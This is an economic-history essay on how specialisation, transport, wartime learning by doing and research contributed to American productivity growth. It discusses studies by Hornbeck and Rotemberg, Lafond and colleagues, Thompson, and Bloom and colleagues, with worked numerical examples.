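Specialisation might also have caused growth, by attracting people to specialised towns, rather than the other way round. The economists addressed this by studying growth caused by immigration. Immigrants tended to settle where people from their own country already lived, so the settlement pattern of 1850 predicts which counties would grow when, say, more Germans arrived decades later. This growth had a similar effect, of 0.21%, which is good evidence for Smith's first proposition. But the effect of access to distant customers is visible only before 1910, while the railway network was still expanding quickly.

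The second proposition links specialisation to invention. Industries with 1% more patents in the previous decade had about 0.4% more job titles. Since specialised workers may also invent things, Carollo and colleagues looked for changes in patenting that specialisation had not caused. They used breakthrough patents, which tend to lead to many further inventions in an industry, and found that 1% more patents led to 0.35% more titles. For small cities, they used libraries funded by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, which earlier research had found to increase local patenting by 10%. In these cities, 1% more patents went with 0.29% more titles.

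They are too confident in treating these results as evidence that invention caused specialisation, because breakthroughs and libraries predict patenting rather weakly. By a common rule of thumb, the F-statistic, a measure of predictive strength, should be at least 10. Theirs ranged from 0.7 to 9.4. A library might also help people train for new kinds of work without anyone inventing anything. Many patents were for new products, which need new kinds of worker even if nobody divides an existing job.

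Smith's third proposition was that specialisation makes workers more productive. In 55 large cities between 1910 and 1940, industries with 1% more job titles had about 0.3% more value added (the value of output minus the cost of materials) per worker. The figure was 0.22% after allowing for the size of the city, its access to markets and the average size of its factories. The number of titles in the average city industry rose from 96 to 185 over these years, which corresponds to an increase of about 15% in value added per worker at the 0.22% rate. The relationship was weaker when the variety index was used instead of the number of titles, and too weak to distinguish from chance when entropy was used.

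The calculation did not allow for machinery. Some of the new job titles, such as "sewing machine operator", existed only because of a machine, so the machine's contribution to output helps make specialisation look productive. The 1899 study is better on this point because it recorded the power source for each operation. It also measured hours of work rather than value added, which can rise just because a firm charges higher prices.

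### Why the order of subtraction matters

Part of the gain from specialisation and machinery depended on having both, as with the ferry and the inventions in the two-village example. A machine for trimming shoes, like the watchmakers' wheel-cutting machine, is a poor investment unless a specialist uses it regularly. Engineers also find it easier to build a machine for one repeated movement than for a whole craft. The 1899 data fit this explanation. Atack and colleagues found that 62% of the tasks created by splitting a hand task into several used steam or water power, compared with 47% of the tasks that factories had kept whole.

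Machines in turn created new specialised jobs. A third of factory tasks had no counterpart in hand production. Of these new tasks, 15% were done by the engineers and firemen who ran the steam engines. Another 20% or so were supervising, inspecting and packing, which factories needed because no single worker was responsible for the finished article.

Sometimes a machine reversed the division of labour. A heavy sewing machine patented in 1893 attached the sole of a shoe and locked its internal support in place in one operation, where a shoemaker had needed two. But Alfred Marshall, the leading British economist of the time, thought machinery increased specialisation overall because it made factories larger and production more complicated.

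For example, suppose an article takes 100 hours to make. Specialisation alone would save 20 hours and machines alone would also save 20, but together they would save 60.

| | Without machines | With machines |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker makes the whole article | 100 hours | 80 hours |
| Workers specialise | 80 hours | 40 hours |

Specialisation accounts for 20 of the 60 hours saved if we subtract it first, and 40 if we subtract machines first. Machines account for the rest. Further measurement would not settle which split is right, because 20 of the hours are saved only when specialisation and machines are combined.

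We could split those 20 hours equally and credit each cause with 30, but neither change would save 30 hours in any actual workshop. We could instead follow the historical order and credit each change with the hours it saved when it was introduced. If a workshop divided its labour in 1820 and bought machines in 1850, it saved 20 hours in 1820 and another 40 in 1850. This describes the workshop's history accurately, but it doesn't show that machines were twice as powerful as specialisation, since the same machines would have saved only 20 hours in 1820, before the workshop divided its labour.

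The problem affects the estimate that machinery accounts for a third of the gap. The 2022 calculation compared powered and unpowered operations inside factories that had already divided their labour, which corresponds to the fall from 80 hours to 40 in the example. It therefore attributes to machinery any savings that required both machinery and divided labour. If American factories resembled the example, the same machines would have saved much less time in an artisan's shop.

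To fill in the rest of such a table, historians would need to observe specialisation without machines. The economic historian Kenneth Sokoloff tried this in 1984 using the 1820 census of manufactures. As Atack and colleagues recount, he found that larger shops were more productive even without water or steam power, although the gains stopped at a fairly small size. But he had assumed that the census left out the owners' labour, so he added it to the figures. This correction matters most for small shops. If an owner and one employee together make goods worth $1,000 a year, output per worker is $1,000 when only the employee is counted and $500 when both are. Margo, who saw no basis for the correction, later applied the test to the censuses of 1850 to 1880 and found that most of the advantage of large shops disappeared without it. It is therefore still uncertain how much specialisation could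 achieve without powered machinery.

### Inventions along the waterways

Atack and colleagues have little doubt that better transport was a critical reason why American manufacturers divided their labour more finely, although Wright's agents did not ask about transport. Railways contributed, but canals and rivers came first. In *Inventive Activity in Early Industrial America* (1988), Sokoloff used patent records from 1790 to 1846 to show that patenting was higher near navigable waterways and rose where new waterways gave people access to larger markets.

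Sokoloff attributes the increase in patents to people inventing more when they expect more sales, but some of it may have had other causes. A patent is worth more to someone with a large market to protect, so a canal could lead people to patent ideas they would have had anyway. Builders also preferred to put canals where trade was already growing.

If a canal leads a potter to invent a better kiln, the gain could count as market growth or as technology. A measure of the pace of innovation should count it as technology, because nobody knew how to build the kiln before, which is Mokyr's test. Someone deciding whether the canal was worth its cost should also include the kiln among the canal's benefits, because the potter would not have invented it without the canal. But adding the canal's full benefit to the kiln's would count the kiln twice.

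The cause of the invention still matters for predicting what comes next. Suppose a new canal doubles the number of people in a county who try to invent, and patents double too. The pace of innovation has doubled, but each inventor is no more successful than before. Patenting will keep rising only if more people take up inventing or inventors get better at it. Once the canal has reached all the customers it can, it provides no further reason for either.

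## American railroads and the size of the market

By 1890 the American railroad network had cost about $8 billion. Estimates of how much the country would have lost that year without it range from 2.7% to 27% of GDP. The lowest estimate counts mainly what the railroads saved on moving freight. The highest is based on the growth of farms, mills and workshops that gained customers through the railroads, and assumes they kept using the same methods.

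### Fogel's social saving

The economic historian Robert Fogel, who shared North's Nobel Prize, made the lowest estimate in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Many historians had treated railroads as indispensable. Fogel asked what it would have cost to move the freight of 1890 by the best alternative, usually a boat for most of the way and a wagon for the rest. He called the extra cost the social saving of the railroads. For a single route it is

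social saving = (cost per ton by boat and wagon − cost per ton by rail) × tons carried

The social saving from railroads depends mostly on how much wagon transport they replaced. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, put the cost of carrying a ton for one mile at 0.49 cents by water, 0.63 cents by rail and 23.1 cents by wagon. At those rates, moving a ton of flour 500 miles costs $3.15 by rail. Moving it 460 miles by boat and 40 by wagon costs about $11.50, of which the wagon accounts for more than $9. The social saving is the difference, a little over $8 a ton.

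Fogel's total came to 2.7% of GDP. Much of it was the lost value of farmland in places he assumed people would have abandoned. He considered the total an upper bound because he calculated it as if people would have shipped exactly the same goods at the higher price. A merchant who gains only $5 by sending a ton of flour to a distant town would stop sending it if the cost rose by $8, and would then lose $5 instead of $8.

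### Market access and the price of land

A railroad can affect a county hundreds of miles away, by opening a route to new customers or by bringing competitors to the old ones. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, summarised these effects in a measure called market access. It adds up the population of all the other counties, and gives people less weight the more it costs to reach them. For a county o, the approximate formula is

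MA(o) = Σ τ(o,d)^(−θ) · L(d)

where L(d) is the population of another county d, and the sum runs over all such counties. The trade cost τ is 1 plus the freight charge as a fraction of the value of the goods, and θ measures how sharply trade falls as that cost rises. Hornbeck and Rotemberg later estimated θ at 3.05 and the average value of a ton of goods at $38.70. With these numbers, a county of 100,000 people counts as about 45,000 if the freight charge is $11.50 a ton, and as about 79,000 if a railroad cuts the charge to $3.15.

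Donaldson and Hornbeck used land prices to estimate the value of this access. They assumed that workers and capital move to wherever they earn most, until they earn the same everywhere. Land cannot move, so if a county gains customers, more people want to farm there and bid up the price of its land until the advantage is gone. On these assumptions, the rise in land values equals the railroads' whole benefit to the economy. Donaldson and Hornbeck calculated that removing all the railroads in 1890 would have lowered the value of American farmland by 60%.

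The land-value method gives a yearly loss of 3.2% of national product, close to Fogel's estimate. The fall in land values sounds far larger, but land earned only a small part of national income. The two methods agree so closely partly because both assume that an extra worker or an extra ton of materials produced just as much as it cost.

### What the manufacturing census recorded

Hornbeck and Rotemberg tested what happens without that assumption. From the manufacturing censuses of 1860, 1870 and 1880, they digitised each industry's revenue, wages, spending on materials and capital in 1,802 counties. They converted the value of the capital into a yearly cost using mortgage interest rates, which averaged 8%. In the average county, manufacturers spent about 80 cents for each dollar of revenue.

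*Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing* (Becker Friedman Institute, 2020) defines a county's productivity as its total revenue minus its total costs, whereas TFP is the ratio of output to inputs. In the paper's example, Amy produces more per unit of input than Sally but will not work for long, so in an afternoon she nets her employer only 10 units and Sally nets 60. A county can likewise increase its revenue net of costs by doing more of what it already does.

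Hornbeck and Rotemberg compared counties in the same state whose market access had grown at different rates. Where access grew by 24% more, revenue grew by 19.2% more. Spending on materials grew by 18.3% more, on labour by 19.6% more and on capital by 15.8% more. The surplus grew by 20.4% more, which is about 4% of revenue.

Railroad companies may have built lines towards places that were about to grow anyway. Hornbeck and Rotemberg therefore controlled for all the track in a county and within 40 miles of it, so that only more distant changes in the network counted. The estimated effect on the surplus fell from 20.4% to 14.2%. They also used the fact that counties on rivers, lakes and canals had less to gain from railroads, because they could already ship cheaply. This gave an effect of 22.1%, with an uncertainty range of 3% to 44%, but the estimate is valid only if counties on water would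 otherwise have grown like the rest. The evidence that access raised the surplus is good, but the size of the effect is less certain.

The manufacturers seem to have expanded without reorganising. The number of establishments rose by 17.2%, while their average size hardly changed. Counties did not concentrate on fewer industries or move from farming into manufacturing. This is surprising because, as Haines and Margo recount, economic historians had long held that better transport raised growth through the division of labour and regional comparative advantage. The census could not record how finely a workshop divided its tasks. But Atack and colleagues found that division of labour depended heavily on the number of workers in a shop, so the unchanged size makes a large gain from it less likely.

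### A hundred dollars of extra inputs

Suppose a weaving mill could spend another $100 on yarn and wages and make cloth worth $130. The owner might still hold back because no bank will lend him the $100, or because he has few competitors and fears that selling more cloth would lower the price of all his cloth. Then a railroad reaches the town and brings new customers, and he expands. Output rises by $130 and costs by $100, so the surplus rises by $30, although the mill uses the same technology as before.

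Whether the country also gains $30 depends on where the inputs came from. If the yarn and the workers would otherwise have produced goods worth $100, the country gains $30. If they came from another mill where they were already producing $130, the other town's loss cancels the gain. If they came from a mill where they produced $110, the country gains $20.

For a whole county the calculation is

change in surplus ÷ revenue = (gR − Σ e·gX) + Σ (e − p)·gX

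Here gR is the growth of revenue and gX the growth of each input. The elasticity e is the percentage rise in revenue when an input rises by 1%, and p is spending on that input as a share of revenue. The first bracket is growth in revenue TFP, the part of revenue growth that input growth does not explain. The last term is the change in allocative efficiency, which is positive when a county uses more of an input that adds more to revenue than it costs.

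With constant returns to scale, the output elasticities of the inputs add up to 1. In the average county, spending on those inputs added up to only 0.8 of revenue. If every input grows by 10%, then for each original dollar of revenue, revenue grows by 10 cents and costs grow by 8 cents. The remaining 2 cents are a gain in allocative efficiency.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg attributed 16.8 percentage points of the 20.4% rise in surplus to allocative efficiency and 3.6 points to revenue TFP, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In their data, productivity in manufacturing as a whole grew by about 2.2% a year between 1860 and 1900, and only about a quarter of this growth came from technical efficiency. Using the full 2.2% to measure the pace of innovation would overstate it about fourfold.

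Standard growth accounting divides all income between labour and capital, so it would count the mill owner's $30 as income from capital. The weights on the inputs then add up to 1, and a 10% increase in every input explains a 10% increase in output, leaving no residual. An ordinary TFP series would therefore omit much of what Hornbeck and Rotemberg call productivity growth. It would still include the gain when workers move from a mill where they produce $110 to one where they produce $130, because output increases while total inputs stay the same.

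### The country without railroads

Comparing counties cannot show how railroads affected the whole country, because some of the workers and materials that one county gained came from others. Hornbeck and Rotemberg therefore built a model of trade and migration among 2,722 counties in 1890, removed the railroads from it, and calculated where people would have lived and what they would have produced. The result depends mainly on how many people they assume the United States would have had without railroads.

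| US population without railroads | Loss of productivity, as a share of GDP | Fall in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 66% smaller | 26.7% | None |
| 51% smaller | 20% | 13% |
| 33% smaller | 14% | 22% |
| Unchanged | 5.5% | 32.7% |

In the top row, people leave or never arrive until those who remain earn as much as workers did with railroads. In the bottom row, everyone stays and crowds into counties near water, where land is scarce and goods cost more. Real wages then fall by a third. The 5.5% excludes most of that fall because the measure counts only output in excess of what firms pay for inputs, including wages.

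A rough calculation accounts for most of the 26.7% loss. Across the economy, the value of what inputs produced exceeded their cost by an average of 13.2% of revenue. Without railroads, the use of inputs would have fallen by about two-thirds, or 1.11 in logarithms. Total sales were 1.6 times GDP because flour, for example, counts once when a miller sells it and again as part of the baker's bread. Multiplying 0.132, 1.11 and 1.6 gives a fall of 0.234 in logarithms, or about 21%. The rest of the loss comes from activity that would have moved from counties with large gaps between value and cost to counties with smaller ones.

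These losses come on top of the extra cost of transport. Even with an unchanged population, adding Fogel's 2.7% to the 5.5% gives 8.2%, three times his estimate. His upper bound fails because he assumed that any activity that stopped for lack of a railroad had been worth only what it cost. If higher freight costs make the weaving mill cut its inputs by $100, the country also loses the $30 surplus, which doesn't appear in any freight bill. Paul David made a related objection in 1969, that Fogel ignored economies of scale.

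Fogel also thought that a larger canal system could have replaced many of the railroads. When Hornbeck and Rotemberg added the canals he had proposed, the loss fell only from 26.7% to 23.5%. Keeping the railroads at double the price would have reduced the loss to 8.7%. They estimated the yearly return to society at 48% of what the network had cost, of which the railroad companies received only 7%. The 48% relies on the top row of the table and would be much lower if fewer people had left. Hornbeck (2025) repeated the main estimates in a lecture, *Amplified Gains from Transportation*.

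### Weak points in the estimate

The largest uncertainty is the gap between what inputs cost and the value of what they produced, which Hornbeck and Rotemberg had to infer from revenue and recorded spending. Any cost the census missed would make the gap look larger. Owners' own labour is a likely omission, since it also complicated Sokoloff's study of small workshops. Hornbeck and Rotemberg raised recorded labour costs to allow for it and found similar effects.

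A harder problem is that the census gives average returns, whereas the argument depends on the return on an extra dollar. If a mill earns $100 on costs of $80, Hornbeck and Rotemberg infer that 10% more inputs would cost $8 and bring in $10. That follows from constant returns to scale, which several studies of nineteenth-century manufacturing support. But if the best sites and managers are already busy, 10% more inputs might bring in only $9, which would halve the gap between revenue and cost. If they brought in $8, the gap would disappear, and so would the whole productivity loss from removing the railroads. An error in returns to scale that would hardly matter in most studies could therefore halve the estimated loss in this one.

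The estimate is also weak because the economists had no comparable figures for farm costs and assumed that farms in each county had the same gaps as its manufacturers. If farms had no gaps, the estimated loss would fall from 26.7% to 16.5%. The result also depends on the average value of a ton of goods. At $50 instead of $38.70, the loss is 23.2%, and at $20 it is 36.1%. The published margin of error, from 24.7% to 26.9%, accounts only for chance variation in the county records, so it makes the estimate look far more precise than it is.

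The 26.7% loss also covers only the United States. Many of the people missing from the top row would have been immigrants, who would have worked in Germany or Ireland instead. Their output there would offset part of the American loss. The figure is therefore too high as an estimate of the loss in world productivity, even if every assumption about American firms is right.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume that losing the railroads would not have made any county's methods worse. Their finding on revenue TFP is consistent with this, but revenue TFP may not reflect an improvement in methods, because a mill that learns to weave more cheaply may lower its prices and earn no more per dollar of inputs. Patenting also increased with the railroads, as it had along the waterways, although some of the added patents were of lower quality. If access to markets led to useful inventions, the total effect of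 the railroads was larger than the estimate.

### The same split in recent American data

Economists can separate technology from allocation in a modern economy too. Baqaee and Farhi (2020), in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, began from a formula that Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an economy where every input earns what it produces, growth in national TFP is

TFP growth = Σ (sales of producer k ÷ GDP) × technical improvement of producer k

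If a steelmaker's sales equal 2% of GDP and it learns to make 10% more steel from the same inputs, national TFP rises by 0.2%. Moving a few workers from one firm to another doesn't change TFP, because they add the same value at both.

That is no longer true when firms charge different markups over cost. From society's point of view, a firm that sells for $130 what costs it $100 produces too little compared with a firm that sells for $105. If workers move from the second firm to the first, the value of output rises. Baqaee and Farhi therefore divide the effect of any change into pure technology and allocative efficiency, and measure the allocative part through changes in the shares of income that go to labour, capital and other factors.

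Baqaee and Farhi found that allocative efficiency accounted for about half of American TFP growth between 1997 and 2015, as high-markup firms gained market share. In the 2017 version of *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, they also estimated that eliminating the misallocation from markups would raise TFP by about 40%. They reduced this estimate to 20% in one revision and 15% in a later one, and they warn that the data are imperfect and that they had to fill in much of what was missing. The finding that reallocation explains half of TFP growth stayed the same in all three versions, but it relies on the same kind of markup data.

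Even if half is the right share to credit to better allocation, invention may have contributed more than the other half. A firm may have a high markup because it invented something that its rivals cannot make. When customers switch to that firm, the gain appears as better allocation in the calculation, even though they would not have switched without the invention.

### One industry's invention, another's market

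The railroad was a new technology, but most of its effect on output appeared in industries that had invented nothing. Dividing the gains by industry would credit transport with cheaper freight and put the weaving mill's extra $30 under textiles, as growth from a larger market. Adding up the technical improvements in each industry would therefore miss most of the railroad's effect. Treating all growth in output as innovation would wrongly imply that the weavers had made discoveries too.

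By Mokyr's test of whether anyone already knew how to do something, the invention of railroads came much earlier than the productivity gain. American companies were already building and running railroads by 1850. Yet Hornbeck and Rotemberg calculate that if the network had stopped growing then, productivity in 1890 would have been 22.3% lower, compared with 26.7% lower without any railroads. More than four-fifths of the gain therefore came from track that companies laid after 1850. Better locomotives and steel rails do not explain this, because the calculation uses the same freight rate per mile for the old network as for the new one. Much of the productivity growth that railroads brought to American manufacturing in the 1870s and 1880s came from extending a technique that engineers had known for half a century.

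## War production in the United States, 1940 to 1945

The Second World War brought American manufacturers one enormous customer almost at once, while the railroads had expanded their markets over several decades. US defence spending rose nearly 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and the country made about two-thirds of all the military equipment that the two sides produced. As factories and shipyards filled the orders, the cost of each aircraft, ship and vehicle fell. The orders grew and then shrank for military reasons, so economists can use the wartime records to estimate how much of the fall in cost came from producing more and how much would have happened anyway.

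### Two explanations for falling costs

In 1936 Theodore Wright published a study of what aeroplanes cost to build. He found that the cost of a given design fell steadily with cumulative output, the total number built so far. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright thought that workers gained experience with the materials and the process, and that they also got better tools. Economists call a fall in unit cost that comes from production experience learning by doing. Wright's law is

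c = k·Z^(−b)

where c is the cost of a unit, Z is cumulative output, k is the cost of the first unit and b measures how quickly costs fall. If b is 0.32, cost falls by 20% every time cumulative output doubles.

The alternative is that cost falls by the same percentage every year, however much anyone produces:

c = m·e^(−a·t)

Here t is time, m is the cost at the start and a is the yearly rate of decline. This time trend is a general form of Moore's law, which described the exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. It represents everything that lowers costs regardless of how many units a firm has made, such as better materials or ideas from other industries. A large order makes costs fall faster if Wright's law is right, but makes no difference if the time trend is right.

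### Why both explanations fit the same data

When output has grown at a steady rate g for a long time, cumulative output grows at the same rate, so Z = n·e^(g·t), where n is its starting value. Putting this into Wright's law gives

c = k·n^(−b)·e^(−b·g·t)

which is a time trend with a = b·g. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. As long as output keeps growing exponentially, an economist can describe the same costs equally well with either formula.

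Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, forecasting costs from the data before a given date and comparing the forecasts with later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but the time trend did almost as well, because production had usually grown exponentially while costs fell exponentially. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, also got useful forecasts for 53 technologies from the time trend alone. A formula can therefore forecast costs well even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

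Output does not have to grow smoothly for the problem to arise. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that cumulative output is much steadier than yearly output, because one good or bad year changes the running total very little. (AI developers have increased computing power and improved their training methods at the same time, which creates a similar difficulty.)

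The two formulas give different forecasts only when growth changes. Suppose cost has fallen by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, and each doubling has taken two years. Then growth slows, and the next doubling takes four years.

| | Fall in cost over four years, doubling every two years | Fall in cost over four years, doubling once |
|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | 36% | 20% |
| Time trend | 36% | 36% |

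This kind of slowdown happens whenever output merely stops growing. A factory that has made 1,000 trucks and keeps making 1,000 a year doubles its cumulative output in one year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four.

### When lower costs cause higher sales

A second difficulty is that people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so falling costs can cause rising output as well as the other way round. William Nordhaus set out a simple model of this in 2014, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) explain in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*

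For example, suppose outside progress lowers the cost of a lamp by 5% a year, and experience has no effect. Sales would grow by 5% a year at a constant price, and every 1% cut in price adds another 1%. Sales and cumulative output then grow by about 10% a year. Cost falls half as fast as output rises, so anyone fitting Wright's law to the data will get a b of 0.5 and conclude that each doubling of cumulative output lowers cost by 29%. If the government subsidised lamps for that reason, production would increase, but the cost of making a lamp would not fall any faster.

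To separate the two explanations, an economist needs both buyers who respond little to price and sales that grow at an uneven rate. If lamp sales grew by a steady 5% a year whatever lamps cost, the estimate of b would be 1, and each doubling would seem to halve the cost.

### Wartime orders

The war came close to meeting both conditions. In 1940 American officials had twelve criteria for placing military contracts, including price. The March 1942 list had only three: speed of delivery, saving the best plants for the most difficult products, and choosing firms that needed the least extra machinery. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

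Price still had some influence. Officials may have favoured the cheaper of two similar aircraft, and an efficient supplier could hope for more orders. But most manufacturers were already working near full capacity, and the armed forces needed ships, tanks and bullets as well as planes, so officials had limited room to choose the cheapest.

Orders also changed abruptly. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to its peak, but the labour needed per car kept falling. This is good evidence against economies of scale as the main cause, since those should have disappeared when monthly output fell. It is weaker evidence for experience rather than the time trend as the cause, because cumulative output and time both kept increasing. To separate those two, we need to know whether costs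 fell faster when cumulative output was growing faster.

### Estimating the shares

Lafond and colleagues tested this with three sets of records:

- Monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles. Most are for aircraft, and 23 come from Ford's archives.
- Early and late unit costs for 523 products, taken partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives.
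- Monthly indices of contract prices for the branches of the War Department.

Their basic equation is

monthly fall in cost = a + b × monthly growth of cumulative output

with all changes measured in logarithms. For labour hours, they estimated a at 2.2% a month and b at about 0.22. In a month when cumulative output grew by 20%, hours per unit would typically fall by about 6.5%. In a month when it grew by 5%, they would fall by about 3.3%. The 2.2% is the fall that would occur even if cumulative output did not grow, so they attribute it to the time trend.

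| Records | Average monthly fall in cost | Fall per doubling of cumulative output | Monthly fall due to the time trend | Time trend's share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs. An ordinary experience curve, which leaves out the time trend, would have shown unit costs falling 7% and contract prices 12% per doubling of cumulative production, nearly twice the estimates with the trend included. It would therefore have greatly exaggerated the effect of orders on these costs.

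They also tested for economies of scale by adding monthly output to the equation and found almost no effect, so returns to scale within these plants were close to constant. The test does not cover the gains from new specialised suppliers that Allyn Young described. If those suppliers built up gradually as orders accumulated, their contribution would appear as an effect of experience.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

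The war weakened the correlation between experience and time but did not eliminate it. The correlations between time, monthly output and cumulative output ranged from 47% to 86%, whereas in an earlier study of the chemical industry they all exceeded 90%. For part of the war, production also resembled ordinary exponential growth. From January 1942 to January 1944, the monthly growth rate of Army Air Forces output typically differed from its average by 4.7 percentage points, but that of cumulative output differed by only 0.6. Much of the useful information therefore comes from the later period, when orders levelled off and fell.

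Contract prices are the least reliable of the three sources. When Lafond and colleagues allowed a separate time trend for each branch of the War Department, the effect of experience disappeared, although the result was too imprecise to rule out their original estimate. They had also left out the Quartermaster branch, whose prices rose. That branch bought goods such as clothing, which manufacturers had made in large quantities before the war.

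Prewar experience is another source of uncertainty. Doubling cumulative output takes one more aircraft if a factory has built only one, but 100 more if it has built 100. American firms had made about 60,000 aircraft before the war and about 300,000 during it, so the three researchers assumed that each model's earlier experience equalled 20% of its wartime production. For the P-61 Black Widow, of which 680 were built, they added 136 hypothetical earlier aircraft to represent what its makers had learned from other planes. Under other assumptions, the time trend's share was often larger, but it rose above about 70% only under implausible ones.

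The evidence for learning held up best in these statistical checks when cost was measured in labour hours, but hours are an incomplete measure of cost and the one that new machinery affects most. If a factory buys more machines, each aircraft needs fewer hours even if nobody has learned anything. The method assumes that firms kept labour and capital in the same proportion, and Lafond and colleagues accept that this may be wrong for a period when the country was adding so much equipment.

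### The Liberty ships

The Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel built in large numbers, had long been a favourite example of learning by doing. One set of wartime records covers 2,458 of these ships completed between December 1941 and December 1944. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in labour per ship to what workers and managers had learned from building earlier ones.

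Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found records of the shipyards' investment and ship quality in the National Archives. Including the new capital figures changed his estimates of the rate of learning considerably. Lafond and colleagues summarise him as finding that learning had been greatly overestimated and that most of the gain in labour productivity came from more capital. Thompson also found that the yards had achieved some of their measured productivity growth by building worse ships.

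A hypothetical shipyard shows how much these omissions can change the estimated rate of learning, even when the records of hours and ships stay the same. Suppose hours per ship fall from 100 to 50 while cumulative output rises from 10 ships to 80. Output has doubled three times, so hours have fallen by 21% per doubling. But if new cranes alone would have cut the hours from 100 to 70, learning explains only the drop from 70 to 50, or 11% per doubling. If the last ship would also have needed 55 hours to match the quality of the first, the rate falls to 8%.

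Quality may be a smaller problem for other war products. Factories mostly built fixed designs, and separate modification centres fitted many of the weapons to aircraft. Boeing's B-17 bomber had only minor changes after the first 134 of the 6,981 aircraft built. But Kazuhiro Mishina rejected learning from cumulative output as the cause of productivity growth at Boeing's Seattle plant, which made the B-17. Using data that included the plant's capital, he found that productivity stopped growing when production was scaled down. Lafond and colleagues reply that this pattern does not hold across their larger set of products.

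Management may also explain differences that a single curve does not show. A 1945 study of wartime shipbuilding found that the rate at which labour costs fell varied more between yards than between types of ship in the same yard. Two yards could therefore build the same number of ships but reduce their labour costs by very different amounts.

### What the war can show about peacetime

Governments often support a new technology in the hope that more production will make it cheaper. Clancy's *How useful are learning curves, really?* gives the example of solar panels, whose cost has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the number installed. If half of that fall came from progress that would have happened anyway, as in the wartime estimates, a subsidy that led to one extra doubling would lower the cost by about 11%. The subsidy might still be worthwhile, but its benefit would be just over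 half of what the ordinary experience curve implies.

Applying the wartime shares to solar panels is risky. Wartime factories made large numbers of a fixed design, while most peacetime products go through many designs. Manufacturers working at full capacity had urgent reasons to get more from every machine, which might have made learning faster than usual. But the government could renegotiate contracts after seeing a firm's actual costs, so firms kept less of what they saved. The effect of experience also varied widely between products, so the roughly equal average split is a poor guide to any one of them.

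Research also makes the comparison harder, because military research grew quickly during the war and Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research figures for individual products. If research lowered costs while output was rising, some of its effect would be attributed to experience. They cite a study of a chemical company in which costs followed cumulative output most closely for products that had their own research projects on production methods. The company could expect to benefit more from this research when it planned to make more of the product. Costs can therefore fall as output grows even when researchers, rather than production workers, find the improvements.

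### Learning by doing as innovation

The half of the cost decline that came with experience cannot simply be treated as the effect of a larger market, and the other half as technological progress, because experience can also lead to technological progress. If a large order leads a welder to discover a faster way of joining two plates, that is technological progress, like the potter's new kiln beside the canal. The yard's costs also fall when a new recruit becomes as fast as the experienced welder beside him, but this adds nothing to society's knowledge.

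Most wartime records do not show how much of the gain in productivity came from discovering better methods and how much came from training workers. Evidence on how learning spreads helps a little. In a modern car factory, what one shift learned also reached the next, so the gains did not come only from individual workers becoming more dexterous. Thompson and a co-author found that experience in one wartime shipyard could lower labour requirements in others, though the size of the effect depended on how they measured it.

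If productivity rose because people learned better methods, the gains should last when production stops. Earlier research had suggested that wartime shipbuilders forgot much of what they learned. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better records and found that they forgot much less, and possibly nothing. This fits the idea that they had gained lasting knowledge, although equipment that remained in the yards between orders, such as cranes, could also have sustained productivity.

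Jovanovic (1995) describes the usual distinction between invention, which comes from research, and improvement, which comes from experience. Improvement has sometimes raised productivity by several hundred per cent, but the efficiency of any one process probably has a limit, so long-run growth depends on inventing new processes. The pace of improvement in shipyards during a wartime boom would therefore be a poor forecast of their pace ten years later.

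Like experience, the time trend is an imperfect measure of technology. It includes new knowledge from elsewhere, but also anything else that lowered the costs of all products at a steady rate, such as a general increase in machinery. One study of manufacturing plants found that the effect of calendar time disappeared, or even reversed, after accounting for how modern their equipment was. Some of the trend may also have come from factories adopting methods that other American firms had developed in the 1930s.

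## American research and productivity since 1930

The United States has had to double its research effort about every 13 years since 1930 to keep productivity growing at a constant rate. Arguments about whether AI systems that do research could make growth explode often start from this estimate. Unlike the wartime cost records, the data behind it include research spending. The estimate compares that spending with growth in total factor productivity (TFP), so any TFP growth that came from larger markets or better allocation of resources counts as a result of research.

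### How TFP became the measure of research output

Ideas have no natural unit, so growth theorists of the early 1990s needed a convention before they could put ideas into an equation. They assumed that each new idea raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so that a steady flow of ideas makes TFP grow at a steady rate. The simplest version is

gA = α·S

where gA is TFP growth, S is the number of researchers and α is research productivity, the growth that each researcher produces. Many models treat α as constant. A country that permanently doubled its number of researchers would then permanently double its growth rate.

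In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested whether α is constant. They accept that the unit is only a convenience, and that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Measured in this unit, the ferry between the two villages would count as a large number of ideas because it raised TFP by 50%, although neither villager had learned anything.

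The equation suits forecasts about AI because a system that can do research adds to S. If we know how growth responded to more human researchers, we can estimate how it would respond to millions of artificial ones. Estimates of that response often use TFP because few other series cover a whole economy for so many decades.

### More researchers, slower growth

Bloom and his three co-authors measured the output of research as average TFP growth in each decade. They based their measure of the input, research effort, on American spending on intellectual property products, which is mostly research and development (R&D) but also includes software, music, books and films. They divided this spending by the average earnings of college graduates, which gives the number of researchers it could have paid for. If spending rises tenfold while graduates' pay rises fivefold, research effort has doubled.

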